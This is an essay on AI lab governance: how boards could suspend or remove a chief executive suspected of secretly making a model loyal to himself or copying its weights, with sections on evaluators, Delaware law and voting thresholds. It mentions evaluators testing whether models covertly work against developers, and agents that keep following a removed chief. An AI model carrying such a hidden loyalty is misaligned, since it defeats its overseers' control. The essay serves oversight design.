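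Auditors can look for problems that no employee has reported. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that from January 2028 an Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance. It also describes a framework in which AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, argues that a credible audit needs deep access to unpublished company information. But Alex Mallen, of the safety research group Redwood Research, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the settings researchers tested. Even with deep access, therefore, a clean test should lower a board's suspicion of a hidden loyalty only a little.

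### How far the promise of embedded evaluators has gone

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged to match him. These evaluators could be excellent witnesses because they would see daily work without depending on the chief executive for promotion.

Anthropic started embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Tom's Guide pointed out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, that the two already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. These ties give Accenture a reason to be lenient, because it has other business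 with Anthropic to lose.

The arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is much closer to the pledge. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR is the only evaluator with that much access. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

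OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data relevant to their tasks. But the tasks are narrow. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will begin with a single large training run, Transluce has six weeks, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

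METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI show how differently the two companies have carried out the same promise.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
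| Publishing | Needs no approval; Anthropic may redact narrow categories | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what staff tell them | No special limit reported | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

Apollo can at least report publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which might alert an attentive director. However, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired weeks earlier, called Altman's promise "an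 awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

For a removal trigger, what the evaluator investigates matters even more than access to Slack. Apollo is looking for models that work against their developers. A model that the chief executive had secretly made loyal to himself might pass, because it would be doing what one of its developers intended. To catch that, an evaluator would have to compare the model's behaviour with instructions the board had approved, and be free to report any discrepancy directly to the independent directors without first asking the company which employees may discuss it.

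## What happens while a removal is contested?

When an evaluator reports a suspicious model to the independent directors, the chief executive will usually have an answer to the accusation. Finding out who is right can take weeks, and a lawsuit over the outcome can take most of a year. Someone has to run the laboratory in the meantime, and the chief executive must not be able to use the delay to do what the accusers fear.

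### Suspension before removal

If a chief executive could do permanent harm, the directors should take away his access first and decide whether to dismiss him later. A court can reinstate him if he was wrongly dismissed, but it can't retrieve a model that he copied to a foreign server when he learned his job was at risk. The directors need less evidence to remove his access than to dismiss him.

The US Supreme Court suggested the same order for government workers in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). It held that a public employer must tell a permanent employee the charges and evidence against him and hear his side before dismissing him. If keeping him at work seemed dangerous, the employer could suspend him with pay. The Constitution does not impose this duty on private companies, but a laboratory could adopt it.

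A power to suspend without warning would also give directors less reason to deceive the chief executive. Allegro's directors hid their plan because they feared what Klaassen might do with his access, and one of them sent him a false explanation of why the company's lawyer would attend the meeting. If a rule had let them cut off his access immediately, they could have told him the truth and argued about his job afterwards.

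A long suspension does much of the same damage as a removal, because staff leave and customers look for other suppliers. The suspension should therefore have a fixed end date, the chief executive should remain on full pay, and the directors should announce that they have reached no conclusion.

### What the suspension has to cover

Signing authority is the simplest power to suspend. Banks and suppliers keep lists of the people whose orders they accept, and they will keep accepting the chief's orders until they receive a new list. The board's secretary should therefore have one ready to send. The suspension should also stop the chief from hiring, dismissing or instructing staff, because otherwise he could ask a loyal subordinate to sign for him.

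Cutting off the chief's access to models and systems takes more work than closing his account. Administrator passwords he has memorised would still work, as would digital keys that let programs sign in on his behalf. AI agents he started the day before may also continue to follow his instructions. Security engineers would have to cancel the keys, stop the agents and check whether any are running under a colleague's name. They should also freeze all copying of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, until two people who do not depend on the chief approve it.

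Those engineers and the guards normally answer to the chief. If he tells them that the directors are staging a hostile takeover, they will have conflicting orders and no way to tell which to follow. Their written instructions should name the directors whose signed notice overrides the chief and give a telephone number for verifying it. A yearly rehearsal would show whether the procedure works. Removing the chief's command of the security staff also prevents him from using them to find out who reported him.

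A suspended chief executive should keep his pay, his board seat and, through his lawyer, access to the documents he needs for his defence. It is harder to settle what he may say. Within a month of his dismissal as Allegro's chief executive, Klaassen emailed ExxonMobil, a major customer, that the company was in a "bitter" shareholder dispute and had become "dysfunctional". He also held events for employees at which he criticised the new management. A suspension can reasonably stop a chief executive from speaking for the company or giving orders. But if it also stopped him from defending himself in public, the staff would hear only the board's version.

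### Choosing an interim chief in advance

The night before they dismissed Altman, OpenAI's directors asked Mira Murati to take over, and within days she was working to bring him back. If they had asked her months earlier, as part of general emergency planning, they could have learned whether she would hold the job against his wishes without revealing any plan to remove him.

A board could name two people each year, a senior manager and a substitute from outside management, and have both agree in writing to serve. The manager would know the business, and the substitute could step in if the manager turned out to be loyal to the chief or involved in the accusation. The chief would know both names and might see the manager as a rival, so dismissing the manager should require the independent directors' consent.

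The interim chief should not be one of the directors who vote on the suspension. At Allegro, probably in September 2012, one director asked another, Raymond Hood, whether he would consider replacing Klaassen. Hood eventually agreed, then voted for the dismissal and became interim chief at the same meeting. Klaassen later claimed that Hood had acted because he wanted the job. The courts never decided whether that was true, but a board could prevent the argument by adopting this rule.

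Interim chiefs need enough authority to pay staff, serve customers, respond to security failures and pause anything that looks dangerous. They should not make decisions that a returning chief could not reverse, such as selling part of the company, issuing new shares, releasing a more capable model or weakening safety rules. They should also have no power to dismiss witnesses or delete records, whichever side would benefit. If a decision of this kind can't wait, for instance because a supplier's contract is about to expire, the independent directors should approve it and record why.

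The board may also be too divided to appoint anyone. Section 226 of the Delaware Code lets any shareholder ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint a custodian to keep the company running. The shareholder must show that the directors are so divided that the business is threatened with irreparable injury, and that the shareholders cannot end the division. At Anthropic, a three-three split might not qualify, because the trust could end it by filling its vacant seat.

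### Section 225 and status quo orders

Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder, a director, or an officer whose title is disputed ask the Court of Chancery to rule on any appointment, removal or resignation. The court can demand the company's records and declare which of two rivals is the chief executive. It moves quickly because, as the law firm Morris James explains, the company and those who do business with it need to know promptly who is in charge.

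Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both own shares in companies registered in Delaware, so they could probably challenge a chief executive's removal in court, but an employee without shares could not. The court would decide whether the removal was valid, not whether it was wise. A chief executive could prove every accusation false and still lose, because a Delaware board needs no cause to remove one.

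While the case lasts, the judge can issue a status quo order, which freezes the company's leadership and limits what it may do. Noble (2014), in *Salamone v. Gorman*, sets out three conditions:

- The order will prevent irreparable harm that is about to happen.
- The side asking for it has a reasonable chance of winning the case.
- Refusing the order would hurt that side more than granting it would hurt the other.

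The case arose from a dispute at Westech, where John Gorman had replaced the chief executive, Gary Salamone, with himself. Noble granted the order a week after the parties finished submitting their arguments. He found that uncertainty over who was lawfully on the board amounted to irreparable harm. Salamone's side had also warned that Gorman would loot the company and destroy its records. Noble thought this speculative or unconvincing, and remarked that Westech could copy its records and store them somewhere safe. A laboratory should copy and secure its computer logs in the same way within the first hour of a suspension.

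The order kept Salamone in office even though he and an ally were refusing to attend board meetings. A freeze therefore helps whoever holds the office when it begins, and an earlier suspension can determine who that is.

Rocket Lawyer's *Plaintiff’s Motion for Entry of a Status Quo Order* (2025) shows how a board can use a status quo order, although it gives only one side's account. Charles Moore, the controlling shareholder and chief executive of the online legal service, had allegedly made the company pay his divorce lawyers. When the matter reached the board, he removed two independent directors. After an investor intervened, he agreed to reinstate them and went on leave in October 2024 while a committee of four directors investigated. On 21 February 2025, all four signed a document dismissing him, effective at 12:30 p.m. Later that day, he removed the two directors again and filed a section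 225 case to confirm their removal.

Tarn's founder needed until Tuesday to change the board, but Moore did it in an afternoon. Delaware law allows this speed because holders of enough votes can act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice, unless the charter forbids it. The committee replied that it had dismissed Moore before he changed the board. Three days later it asked for a status quo order, arguing that Moore had not acted as an officer for months and so was not one under the status quo. If he had still been working as an officer that morning, he could have argued that the status quo kept him in office.

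The usual terms of standstill orders suit ordinary companies better than laboratories. An order typically allows extraordinary actions only after seven days' notice to the other side, according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Provides Guidelines On Standstill Orders*. In a dispute over a bank's parent company, the Delaware Court of Chancery also required approval from the court or every director if the other side objected. That order covered contracts outside the ordinary course of business, but training a stronger model and moving its weights to a new data centre are ordinary business at a frontier laboratory. A laboratory's lawyers should therefore ask the judge to name such actions in the order.

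The court can punish a director or officer who disobeys, but section 227 caps the company's penalty for disobeying an order in such a case at $5,000, a negligible sum for a frontier AI laboratory.

### How long a contest lasts

Klaassen sued on 5 June 2013 and got a ruling after trial 128 days later, on 11 October. He appealed on 23 October. Delaware's Supreme Court agreed the next day to expedite the case and decided it on 14 March 2014. The lawsuit lasted just over nine months. At Westech, Noble froze the leadership in July 2014 but did not strike down Gorman's bylaw until 2015.

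A victory at trial does not always end the restrictions. In Klaassen's case, the Court of Chancery kept part of the freeze in force during the appeal. It took a similar middle course in a partnership dispute, *Soleimani et al. v. Hakkak et al.* (2024).

A lawsuit that takes nine months is quick, but a laboratory can train and release several models in that time. Whoever holds the interim powers will make most of the decisions the two sides were fighting about.

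### Why Klaassen lost

*Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Jacobs, 2014) describes how Klaassen, Allegro's chief executive, had plenty of general warning that he might be dismissed but did not know the date. Allegro had projected revenue of $85 million for 2010 and earned less than $35 million. In the summer of 2012, Hood told Klaassen that three votes would be enough to dismiss him, and Klaassen confirmed this with the company's lawyer. In September, two directors warned him that his job was in jeopardy.

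The other four directors decided in mid-October to dismiss Klaassen, held two preparatory calls and asked a law firm to draft the resolution. On 1 November, before a regular board meeting, Hood emailed Klaassen to ask whether the company's general counsel could attend to discuss the investors' right to sell back their shares. The directors actually needed the general counsel there to carry out the dismissal. Near the end of the meeting they asked Klaassen to leave the room, confirmed their decision, and told the general counsel and the finance chief. They then called Klaassen back and held the vote, in which he abstained.

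Klaassen argued that he was entitled to advance notice of the vote. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes his claim as a special right for a "super-director", someone who is both an officer and a director and can change who sits on the board. Notice would have let him replace his opponents before they voted. The court rejected his argument because the directors had acted at a regular meeting. The earlier cases he cited involved special meetings, which require advance notice to directors.

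This distinction creates a difficulty for a laboratory if the chief may be copying a model. The board can't wait for its next regular meeting, but calling a special meeting of the full board would warn him. A standing committee of independent directors with authority to suspend him should avoid the problem because he would not be a member. Rocket Lawyer's committee acted this way, without a meeting of the full board.

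Klaassen's second argument was that the directors had deceived him. The justices stressed that they did not approve of deception but did not decide whether the false email was serious enough to matter. They held that a decision obtained by deceit is "voidable", meaning it stands until a court cancels it, rather than "void", meaning it never has any effect. The court may refuse to cancel a voidable decision if the person complaining has behaved as though he accepted it, which lawyers call acquiescence.

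Klaassen had done so repeatedly. He helped Hood settle in, negotiated a consulting contract under which he would report to the chief executive, and said he would hold Hood accountable for results. He also signed a document removing Hood from the audit committee on the ground that employees could not serve on it, which made sense only if Hood was now the chief executive.

He waited seven months to sue. The trial judge held that this delay barred his claim under the doctrine of laches. The Supreme Court relied only on acquiescence, which turned on what he did during those months, and did not decide whether the delay itself barred the claim. A chief executive who objects in writing on the first day and sues within a week gives a court no such reason to reject his claim, and the directors might then have to answer for their deceit.

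### When a judge can remove someone

Section 225(c) lets the Court of Chancery itself remove a director, but only if a court has already convicted him of a felony connected with his duties to the company or found, in a judgment on the merits, that he broke his duty of loyalty to it. The company, or a shareholder acting on its behalf, must then bring a second case, in which the judge must find that he acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company.

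Neither an indictment nor strong evidence that no court had tested would be enough. The provision covers directors but not officers, so a chief executive could lose his board seat and keep his job. It also does not bar a controlling shareholder from voting himself back onto the board. It is too slow for an emergency, but it might eventually help a company whose founder had looted it and whose other shareholders could not outvote him.

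Elon Musk did ask a court to remove Altman, but by a different route, suing in federal court in California under the law of charitable trusts and unjust enrichment. *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims* (Lyn, 2026) reports that Musk wanted Altman and Greg Brockman removed from OpenAI's leadership, the company's 2025 restructuring reversed, and up to $134 billion in gains returned. He argued that they had betrayed a charity to which he had given about $38 million.

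On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed these claims, according to De Vynck's *All of Musk's claims in lawsuit against OpenAI rejected in federal trial*. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises, so the outcome does not show that Altman deserved to stay or that a judge would have been willing to remove him.

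The dispute was still unresolved in August. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that Musk had asked for an early final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but the judge had not granted one and Musk had not yet appealed. His antitrust claims were continuing alongside court-ordered mediation.

Musk also owned a competing laboratory, and OpenAI argued that he was using the lawsuit to damage a rival. Any right to ask a judge to remove a chief executive will attract people with that motive. Restricting the right to shareholders does little to exclude them once a laboratory is listed, because a competitor can buy a share. Section 225(c) requires an earlier conviction or judgment, which is a better safeguard, but this also excludes an honest shareholder who has discovered something urgent.

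### What the chief should get at a hearing

Delaware law lets a board dismiss its chief executive without a hearing, but OpenAI's directors faced serious consequences for doing so. A hearing would also help directors discover that an accusation is wrong before they act on it.

The chief executive needs to know what he is accused of doing. He cannot rebut "loss of confidence", but he can answer "on 3 March you ordered an engineer to remove a safety test" with a calendar or a witness. The company should give him the main accusation in writing within an hour of the suspension and the supporting evidence within a day. It should also pay for a lawyer of his choosing, up to a fixed limit, because it will be paying for its own.

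Some evidence will be sensitive. American criminal courts face the same problem with classified documents, and the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve a summary in their place if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. British courts sometimes appoint a "special advocate", a lawyer who sees the secret evidence and challenges it for the accused but normally cannot discuss it with him.

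Unlike most defendants, a laboratory chief already knows the company's technical secrets, so the directors would rarely have good reason to hide a model's test results from him. They would have better reason to withhold the names of employees who reported him and intelligence supplied by a government. In those cases, a special advocate with a security clearance could question the source while the chief saw a summary. If the summary is too vague for him to answer, the directors should not rely on that evidence to remove him permanently.

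The reviewer should have taken no part in the suspension. At Rocket Lawyer, two of the four directors who investigated Moore were the two he had removed a few months earlier. They may have been fair, and the committee hired a former Delaware judge to lead its legal team, but Moore had an obvious reason to doubt them. A retired judge or arbitrator whom the board and the chief executive choose together when he takes the job would be harder to dismiss as an enemy.

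This review must leave the board free to dismiss the chief executive without cause. The reviewer could decide whether the accusation is proven and whether the suspension may continue, while the directors decide whether the chief executive keeps the job. If the reviewer clears the chief executive, the directors could still vote for dismissal, but they would have to do so openly and could no longer cite the accusation as their reason.

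### If the reviewer misses the deadline

Reviewers fall ill, and evidence arrives late. The rule must settle what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

Returning the chief automatically if the board doesn't decide in time gives the board a reason to act quickly, and it prevents anyone from keeping an innocent chief out by doing nothing. But it raises the risk of restoring a dangerous person, and it gives a guilty chief a reason to withhold evidence and ask for adjournments. Section 4 of the 25th Amendment makes the same choice for presidents.

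If the suspension continues automatically, the rule errs on the side of excluding a harmless chief executive. Delay no longer helps a guilty one, but it helps directors with a weak case, who can get rid of him without ever proving it. Suspensions of American bank officials work roughly this way, normally lasting until the agency's case ends.

The better default depends on how long the extra delay lasts. In the earlier invented example, a chief who showed one warning sign had a 17 per cent chance of being dangerous, and keeping a dangerous chief did 60 units of harm. Bringing him back therefore does about 10 units of expected harm. Suppose suspending a harmless chief does 5 units of harm every two weeks. Given the 83 per cent chance that he is harmless, each extra fortnight does about 4 units of expected harm. For about the first five weeks, continuing the suspension does less expected harm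 than bringing him back. After that, he should return. The exact figure means little, because all the inputs are guesses and a dangerous chief might not do all his harm at once. But the calculation supports one short extension followed by automatic return.

If the chief executive returns before the reviewer finishes, he could regain his office and his authority over ordinary business while the freeze on model weights stays in place until the review ends. He might try to get around the freeze by giving orders to subordinates, so it would have to cover those orders as well as his own account. Any delay he causes, for instance by refusing to hand over a device, should not count towards the deadline.

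### An illustrative timetable

The following timetable is hypothetical, and no company has adopted it. It uses the version of Tarn AI in which a separate class of stock elects three of the five directors, so the founder cannot replace them. Those three form a standing committee with power to suspend him.

An engineer tells the committee that the founder asked her to modify a copy of Tarn's newest model so that it would obey him over anyone else. The logs show a computing job of 40,000 chip-hours with no project name. The founder admits ordering the job but denies her account of it. He claims he was testing whether thieves could alter a stolen model, and kept the work secret because he suspected a leak.

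| Time | What happens | Staff learn | Cloud suppliers learn | Investors learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The committee suspends the founder; two officers close his access | Only those two officers know | To refuse his orders and block transfers of model weights | Nothing yet |
| Hour 1 | The interim chief takes over; an outside custodian receives copies of the logs | He is on paid suspension, what kind of accusation he faces, and who is in charge | Who may now give orders | The same statement as staff, at the same moment |
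| Day 1 | The founder receives the evidence and replies through a lawyer | That he disputes the accusation, and the date of the next update | Nothing new | The same as staff |
| Day 3 | The reviewer decides whether the evidence is credible enough to continue the suspension | The result | Whether the restrictions remain | The result |
| Day 14 | The reviewer decides whether the accusation is proven, or takes one extension | The finding and a short explanation, or the new deadline | Any change in who may give orders | The same as staff, plus any effect on the business |
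| Day 28 | If there is still no decision, the founder returns without access to model weights | What he may and may not do | To keep blocking transfers | The same as staff |
| Day 30 | If the reviewer has decided, the board restores or removes him | The vote and the reasons | The permanent list of people who may give orders | The vote and the reasons |
| Day 37 | Last day for him to sue under his contract; either side may seek a status quo order | That a court will decide | The terms of any order | The terms of any order |
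| About day 165 | The Court of Chancery rules | The ruling | Any change in who may give orders | The ruling |
| About day 319 | Delaware's Supreme Court decides the appeal | The final result | The final list | The final result |

The last two dates assume that the courts take as long as they did in Klaassen. Section 225 sets no deadline for suing, so the seven-day limit would have to come from the founder's contract, and a court might refuse to enforce the limit.

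Suppliers hear first because they have to act. They do not need to know the accusation, and a supplier that is also an investor should get the fuller statement only when the other investors do. In 2023 Microsoft was both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it, and its chief executive learned of Altman's dismissal a minute before the public did, according to a report relayed by Fortune (2023). With no role prepared for it, Microsoft could only choose a side. The statement to Tarn's staff should also say whether a specific event led to the decision, something Sutskever did not tell OpenAI's employees.

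The reviewer's first decision, on day 3, is fairly easy. She has a real log entry, a witness with first-hand knowledge and no record of board approval, so she continues the suspension. By day 14 the investigators have examined the altered model and searched for a written plan for a theft test. If the tamper-evident records contain a plan from before the job began, and the model obeys the founder no more than it obeys anyone else, she clears him. He returns that afternoon, and the board adds the project to its secret register.

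If the only plan dates from the day after the engineer complained, and the model carries out requests from the founder that it refuses from others, she finds the accusation proven. The board removes him on day 30 by at least three votes to two. When he sues, the judge will ask whether the directors held their seats lawfully and voted properly, and will have little reason to study the model, so his best chance of clearing his name was in the first two weeks. If he somehow wins the final appeal on day 319, he will return to a company that somebody else has run for more than ten months.

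## How can the power be protected from both capture and abuse?

In the Tarn AI timetable, any two of the three committee members can suspend the founder. If two are his friends, he keeps his access however dangerous he is, while two who want his job may suspend him even if he is harmless. Capture means the chief or his allies control the deciding body, so it fails to act when it should. Abuse means somebody uses the power to remove a chief who should stay, for profit, rivalry or political gain. Many safeguards against one of these failures make the other more likely, and the voting threshold is the clearest example.

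### What a sixth vote changes

Suppose nine people decide on removal. The chief controls each of them with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the members he does not control vote correctly. The chance that he controls exactly *k* of the nine is

C(9, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from nine. For five members this gives 126 × 0.00243 × 0.2401, or 7.4 per cent.

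If removal takes five votes, a dangerous chief executive survives when he controls at least five of the nine members. The chance of that is 9.9 per cent. If removal takes six votes, he needs to control only four. The chance that he controls exactly four is 17.2 per cent, so his total chance of surviving rises to 27 per cent.

Now suppose that the chief is harmless and hostile outsiders control each member with the same probability. The outsiders succeed 9.9 per cent of the time under the five-vote rule and 2.5 per cent of the time under the six-vote rule, which requires them to control one more member.

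| Votes needed, out of nine | Dangerous chief stays | Harmless chief is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 27.0% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 53.7% | 0.4% |

Requiring a sixth vote therefore raises the risk of keeping a dangerous chief by about 17 percentage points and lowers the risk of removing a harmless one by about 7. In the earlier invented example, the first error did 60 units of harm and the second did 40. On those figures, the sixth vote is worth requiring only if hostile campaigns against harmless chiefs are at least three and a half times as common as dangerous chiefs. Nobody knows the true ratio, but a designer who wants a two-thirds rule, like the one OpenAI reportedly has, should be willing to defend one that high.

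Empty seats also help the chief if removal requires a majority of all nine seats, including vacant ones. With two vacancies, removal still takes five votes, but only seven people can cast them, so the chief is safe if he controls any three. His chance of surviving rises from 9.9 to 35 per cent.

### Why extra members can be worthless

A larger body is harder to control if its members are independent. Under a simple majority rule, a dangerous chief executive stays in office 22 per cent of the time with three members, 10 per cent with nine and 5 per cent with fifteen. But this improvement depends entirely on the members' independence, which is rare on real boards.

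In the extreme case, one person appoints all nine members and they all vote as that person wishes. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the chief executive controls the appointer, he has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. Changing the voting threshold or adding members would not alter that chance.

If three appointers each choose three loyal members, the chief has to control two of the appointers to survive. He survives 22 per cent of the time, the same as with a body of three. Moving from five votes to six makes no difference, because each appointer's three members vote together.

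Friendships and investments have a subtler effect, because they can bias many members towards the same chief. Suppose that half of all chiefs are so well liked, or have made the members so rich, that each member has a 50 per cent chance of siding with them regardless of the evidence. For the other half, the chance is 10 per cent. The average is still 30 per cent, but a dangerous chief now survives a five-vote rule 25 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. Raising the number of members to fifteen doesn't lower the 25 per cent, because the popular chiefs still survive half the time and the others almost never do.

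A falling share price could influence all shareholding members at once. When a laboratory adds a member, it should therefore ask whether the pressures that could sway this person differ from those that could sway the others. A retired judge with no shares may add more protection than three more technology investors, even if the investors know much more about AI.

### Anthropic's trustees and the Cuéllar move

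According to Anthropic, its board chose the first five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 after a year-long search. The trustees have since elected their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when it announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026. Consultation may be harmless, and it lets the company point out conflicts of interest that the trustees have missed. But it also gives management a chance to discourage candidates it would find difficult.

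The trust had four trustees when Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which reduced the number to three, as Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Christopher Stubbs brought it back to four in October, leaving the one vacancy that Zinner found in the final prospectus.

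The vacant fifth seat affects how easily a chief executive can block the trust. If decisions need a majority of serving trustees and the chief has a 0.3 probability of controlling each one independently, he can block a full trust of five 16 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 22 per cent with three trustees and 35 per cent with four. It is highest with four because two allies can force a tie, which leaves the board unchanged. On these assumptions, appointing Stubbs made the trust easier for a chief to block until somebody fills the fifth seat, although it also made the trust harder for outsiders to misuse.

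No public evidence suggests that Cuéllar did the company any favours during his roughly seven months as a trustee, but his move sets a troubling example for the trustees who remain. Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Weinberg and Pau, but are not allowed to own shares in the company, as executives are. A trustee who hopes to become an executive has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who make those appointments.

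Trustees also serve one-year terms. If the same majority vote decides on renewals, three of four trustees could drop a colleague within a year for repeatedly asking awkward questions about the chief executive. Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, still serves. Another original trustee, Paul Christiano, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people are qualified to oversee a laboratory, and many of them have worked, or will work, with the people they oversee.

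### Other routes to capture

A chief who cannot choose or hire the members can still control what they know. Anthropic's trustees often attend board meetings, according to Weinberg and Pau, so they have more contact with the company than their formal rights suggest. But management usually writes the papers for these meetings. A chief can also put a damaging test result on page 900 of a report he sends the night before, and still say he disclosed it.

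If the chief's allies have the votes, they can change the rules more quickly than the members. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, according to loops, and again two months later for its listing. Neither amendment was prompted by a dispute over the chief, but together they moved an investor seat into the general vote and created the founders' share. An ordinary corporate event can therefore change who can remove whom while most people are paying attention to the share price.

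The last route is to punish the body after it has acted. Fortune reports that OpenAI's safety-minded directors were off the board once Altman returned. At Rocket Lawyer, by the directors' account, Charles Moore removed two of the four people who had just dismissed him. Doing this once may be enough to deter later directors, who know what happened to their predecessors.

### Routes to abuse

Investors who want faster sales can press for a chief's removal without accusing him of anything. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets under terms in Anthropic's listing documents, Rijo reports. Suppose the chief of a laboratory with similar terms delays a model for three months because it failed a safety test, and the company misses its target. Directors who worry about the funding can dismiss him without cause, and a court would treat this as an ordinary business decision. Investors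 would struggle to get the votes for this at Anthropic, whose prospectus warns that its structure could make it harder to remove directors through a shareholder vote, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The same structure would also protect a reckless chief from worried investors.

Rival executives are harder to exclude because the deputy who sees the chief every day is often both the best witness and the most likely successor. Barring witnesses from becoming interim chief would remove their motive to lie. But it would also have ruled out Mira Murati at OpenAI, and a chief could use the rule to disqualify a successor he feared by making her a witness. It seems better to let witnesses serve as interim chief but bar them from the permanent job for a year unless the reviewer has confirmed their accounts.

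A hostile government can get a company's own directors to remove its chief executive. In June 2026, some months after the Pentagon dispute began, Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models during a disagreement with the Trump administration over their cybersecurity, NDTV Profit reported. An official in such a dispute could privately tell a director that the trouble would end if the chief left. The board would then dismiss him under its ordinary powers, and the minutes would not show the government's role. A rule could require directors to tell the reviewer about any contact with officials concerning the chief. The rule depends on their honesty, but a director who concealed such a conversation would at least have broken a clear duty.

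Fabricated evidence has already led an employer to remove an innocent manager temporarily. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school system took him out of the school, and he received threats. In April police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and accused him of making the recording with AI because Eiswert had been looking into his use of school money. It took about three months to establish this, even though the forger was a school employee with consumer software, and people at a frontier laboratory have much better tools.

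Tamper-evident logs offer limited protection because they show only that nobody has altered an entry since the system wrote it, not that the entry was true. An engineer who had stolen the chief's password could start a suspicious computing job in his name, and the log would record that the chief had ordered it. Before a permanent removal, the reviewer should look for confirmation from a system that an impostor could not have reached, such as the building's door records or the physical security key that the chief uses to sign in. This would take too long for a short suspension, so a single credible source has to be enough in that case.

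### What the defences cost

The most direct way to reduce correlation among members is to have separate bodies appoint them. A laboratory might let its trust choose three members, its employees three and an outside scientific body three. This reduces unity somewhat, since members may see themselves as delegates of whoever chose them. Each additional appointer also gives hostile parties another route to influence. If a government department chose three of the nine members, it would need only two more votes to remove a chief executive who had refused it a contract.

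Fixed, staggered terms slow capture. If five members serve five years each and one term ends every year, a chief who controls every new appointment still needs three years to fill a majority of the seats. If terms are also non-renewable, members don't need to please anyone to be reappointed. But staggering also makes a captured majority slow to replace, and three years is a long time at a frontier laboratory. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, large American companies have mostly gone back to electing all directors every year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. A compromise is to let a court, or the other members unanimously, remove a member for serious misconduct before the term ends.

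A cooling-off period would deal with moves like Cuéllar's. American law already bars a senior bank examiner who has been responsible for a particular bank from accepting pay from it for a year after leaving the job. The same rule would have kept Cuéllar out of Anthropic's management until August 2027. It would also shrink the pool of candidates, especially among younger researchers who expect to spend their careers at laboratories. California, where most of the laboratories are, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from taking jobs, so it would probably be simpler for the company to bind itself not to hire its overseers than to make the overseers promise not to apply. A year may be too short, because a chief executive can promise an overseer a job that starts once the year is over.

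The deciding body needs its own money and its own lawyers, because a company lawyer who takes instructions from the chief executive every day cannot easily advise on dismissing him. A reserve of $20 million would cost relatively little, about 0.1 per cent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. The company should pay it into an outside account in advance, so that nobody can stop the payment during a dispute. The main drawback is that a well-funded body can keep a bad case going, and a law firm that bills by the hour will seldom advise it to stop. A cap on spending for each dispute would limit both problems.

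#### Different thresholds for suspension and removal

A short suspension does less harm than removal, so suspending the chief can require fewer votes than removing him. In the nine-member example, if suspension took four votes and removal took five, a dangerous chief would escape suspension only 2.5 per cent of the time. Hostile outsiders could get a harmless chief suspended 27 per cent of the time, but removed only 10 per cent of the time.

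This has two drawbacks. A minority could suspend the chief repeatedly, so a second suspension within a year should require either new evidence or a majority. The low threshold also provides only a delay. If the members he controls are still there when the suspension ends, they can vote to bring him back. The split helps if evidence found during the suspension changes some minds, or if the delay keeps him away from the systems while somebody replaces a compromised member.

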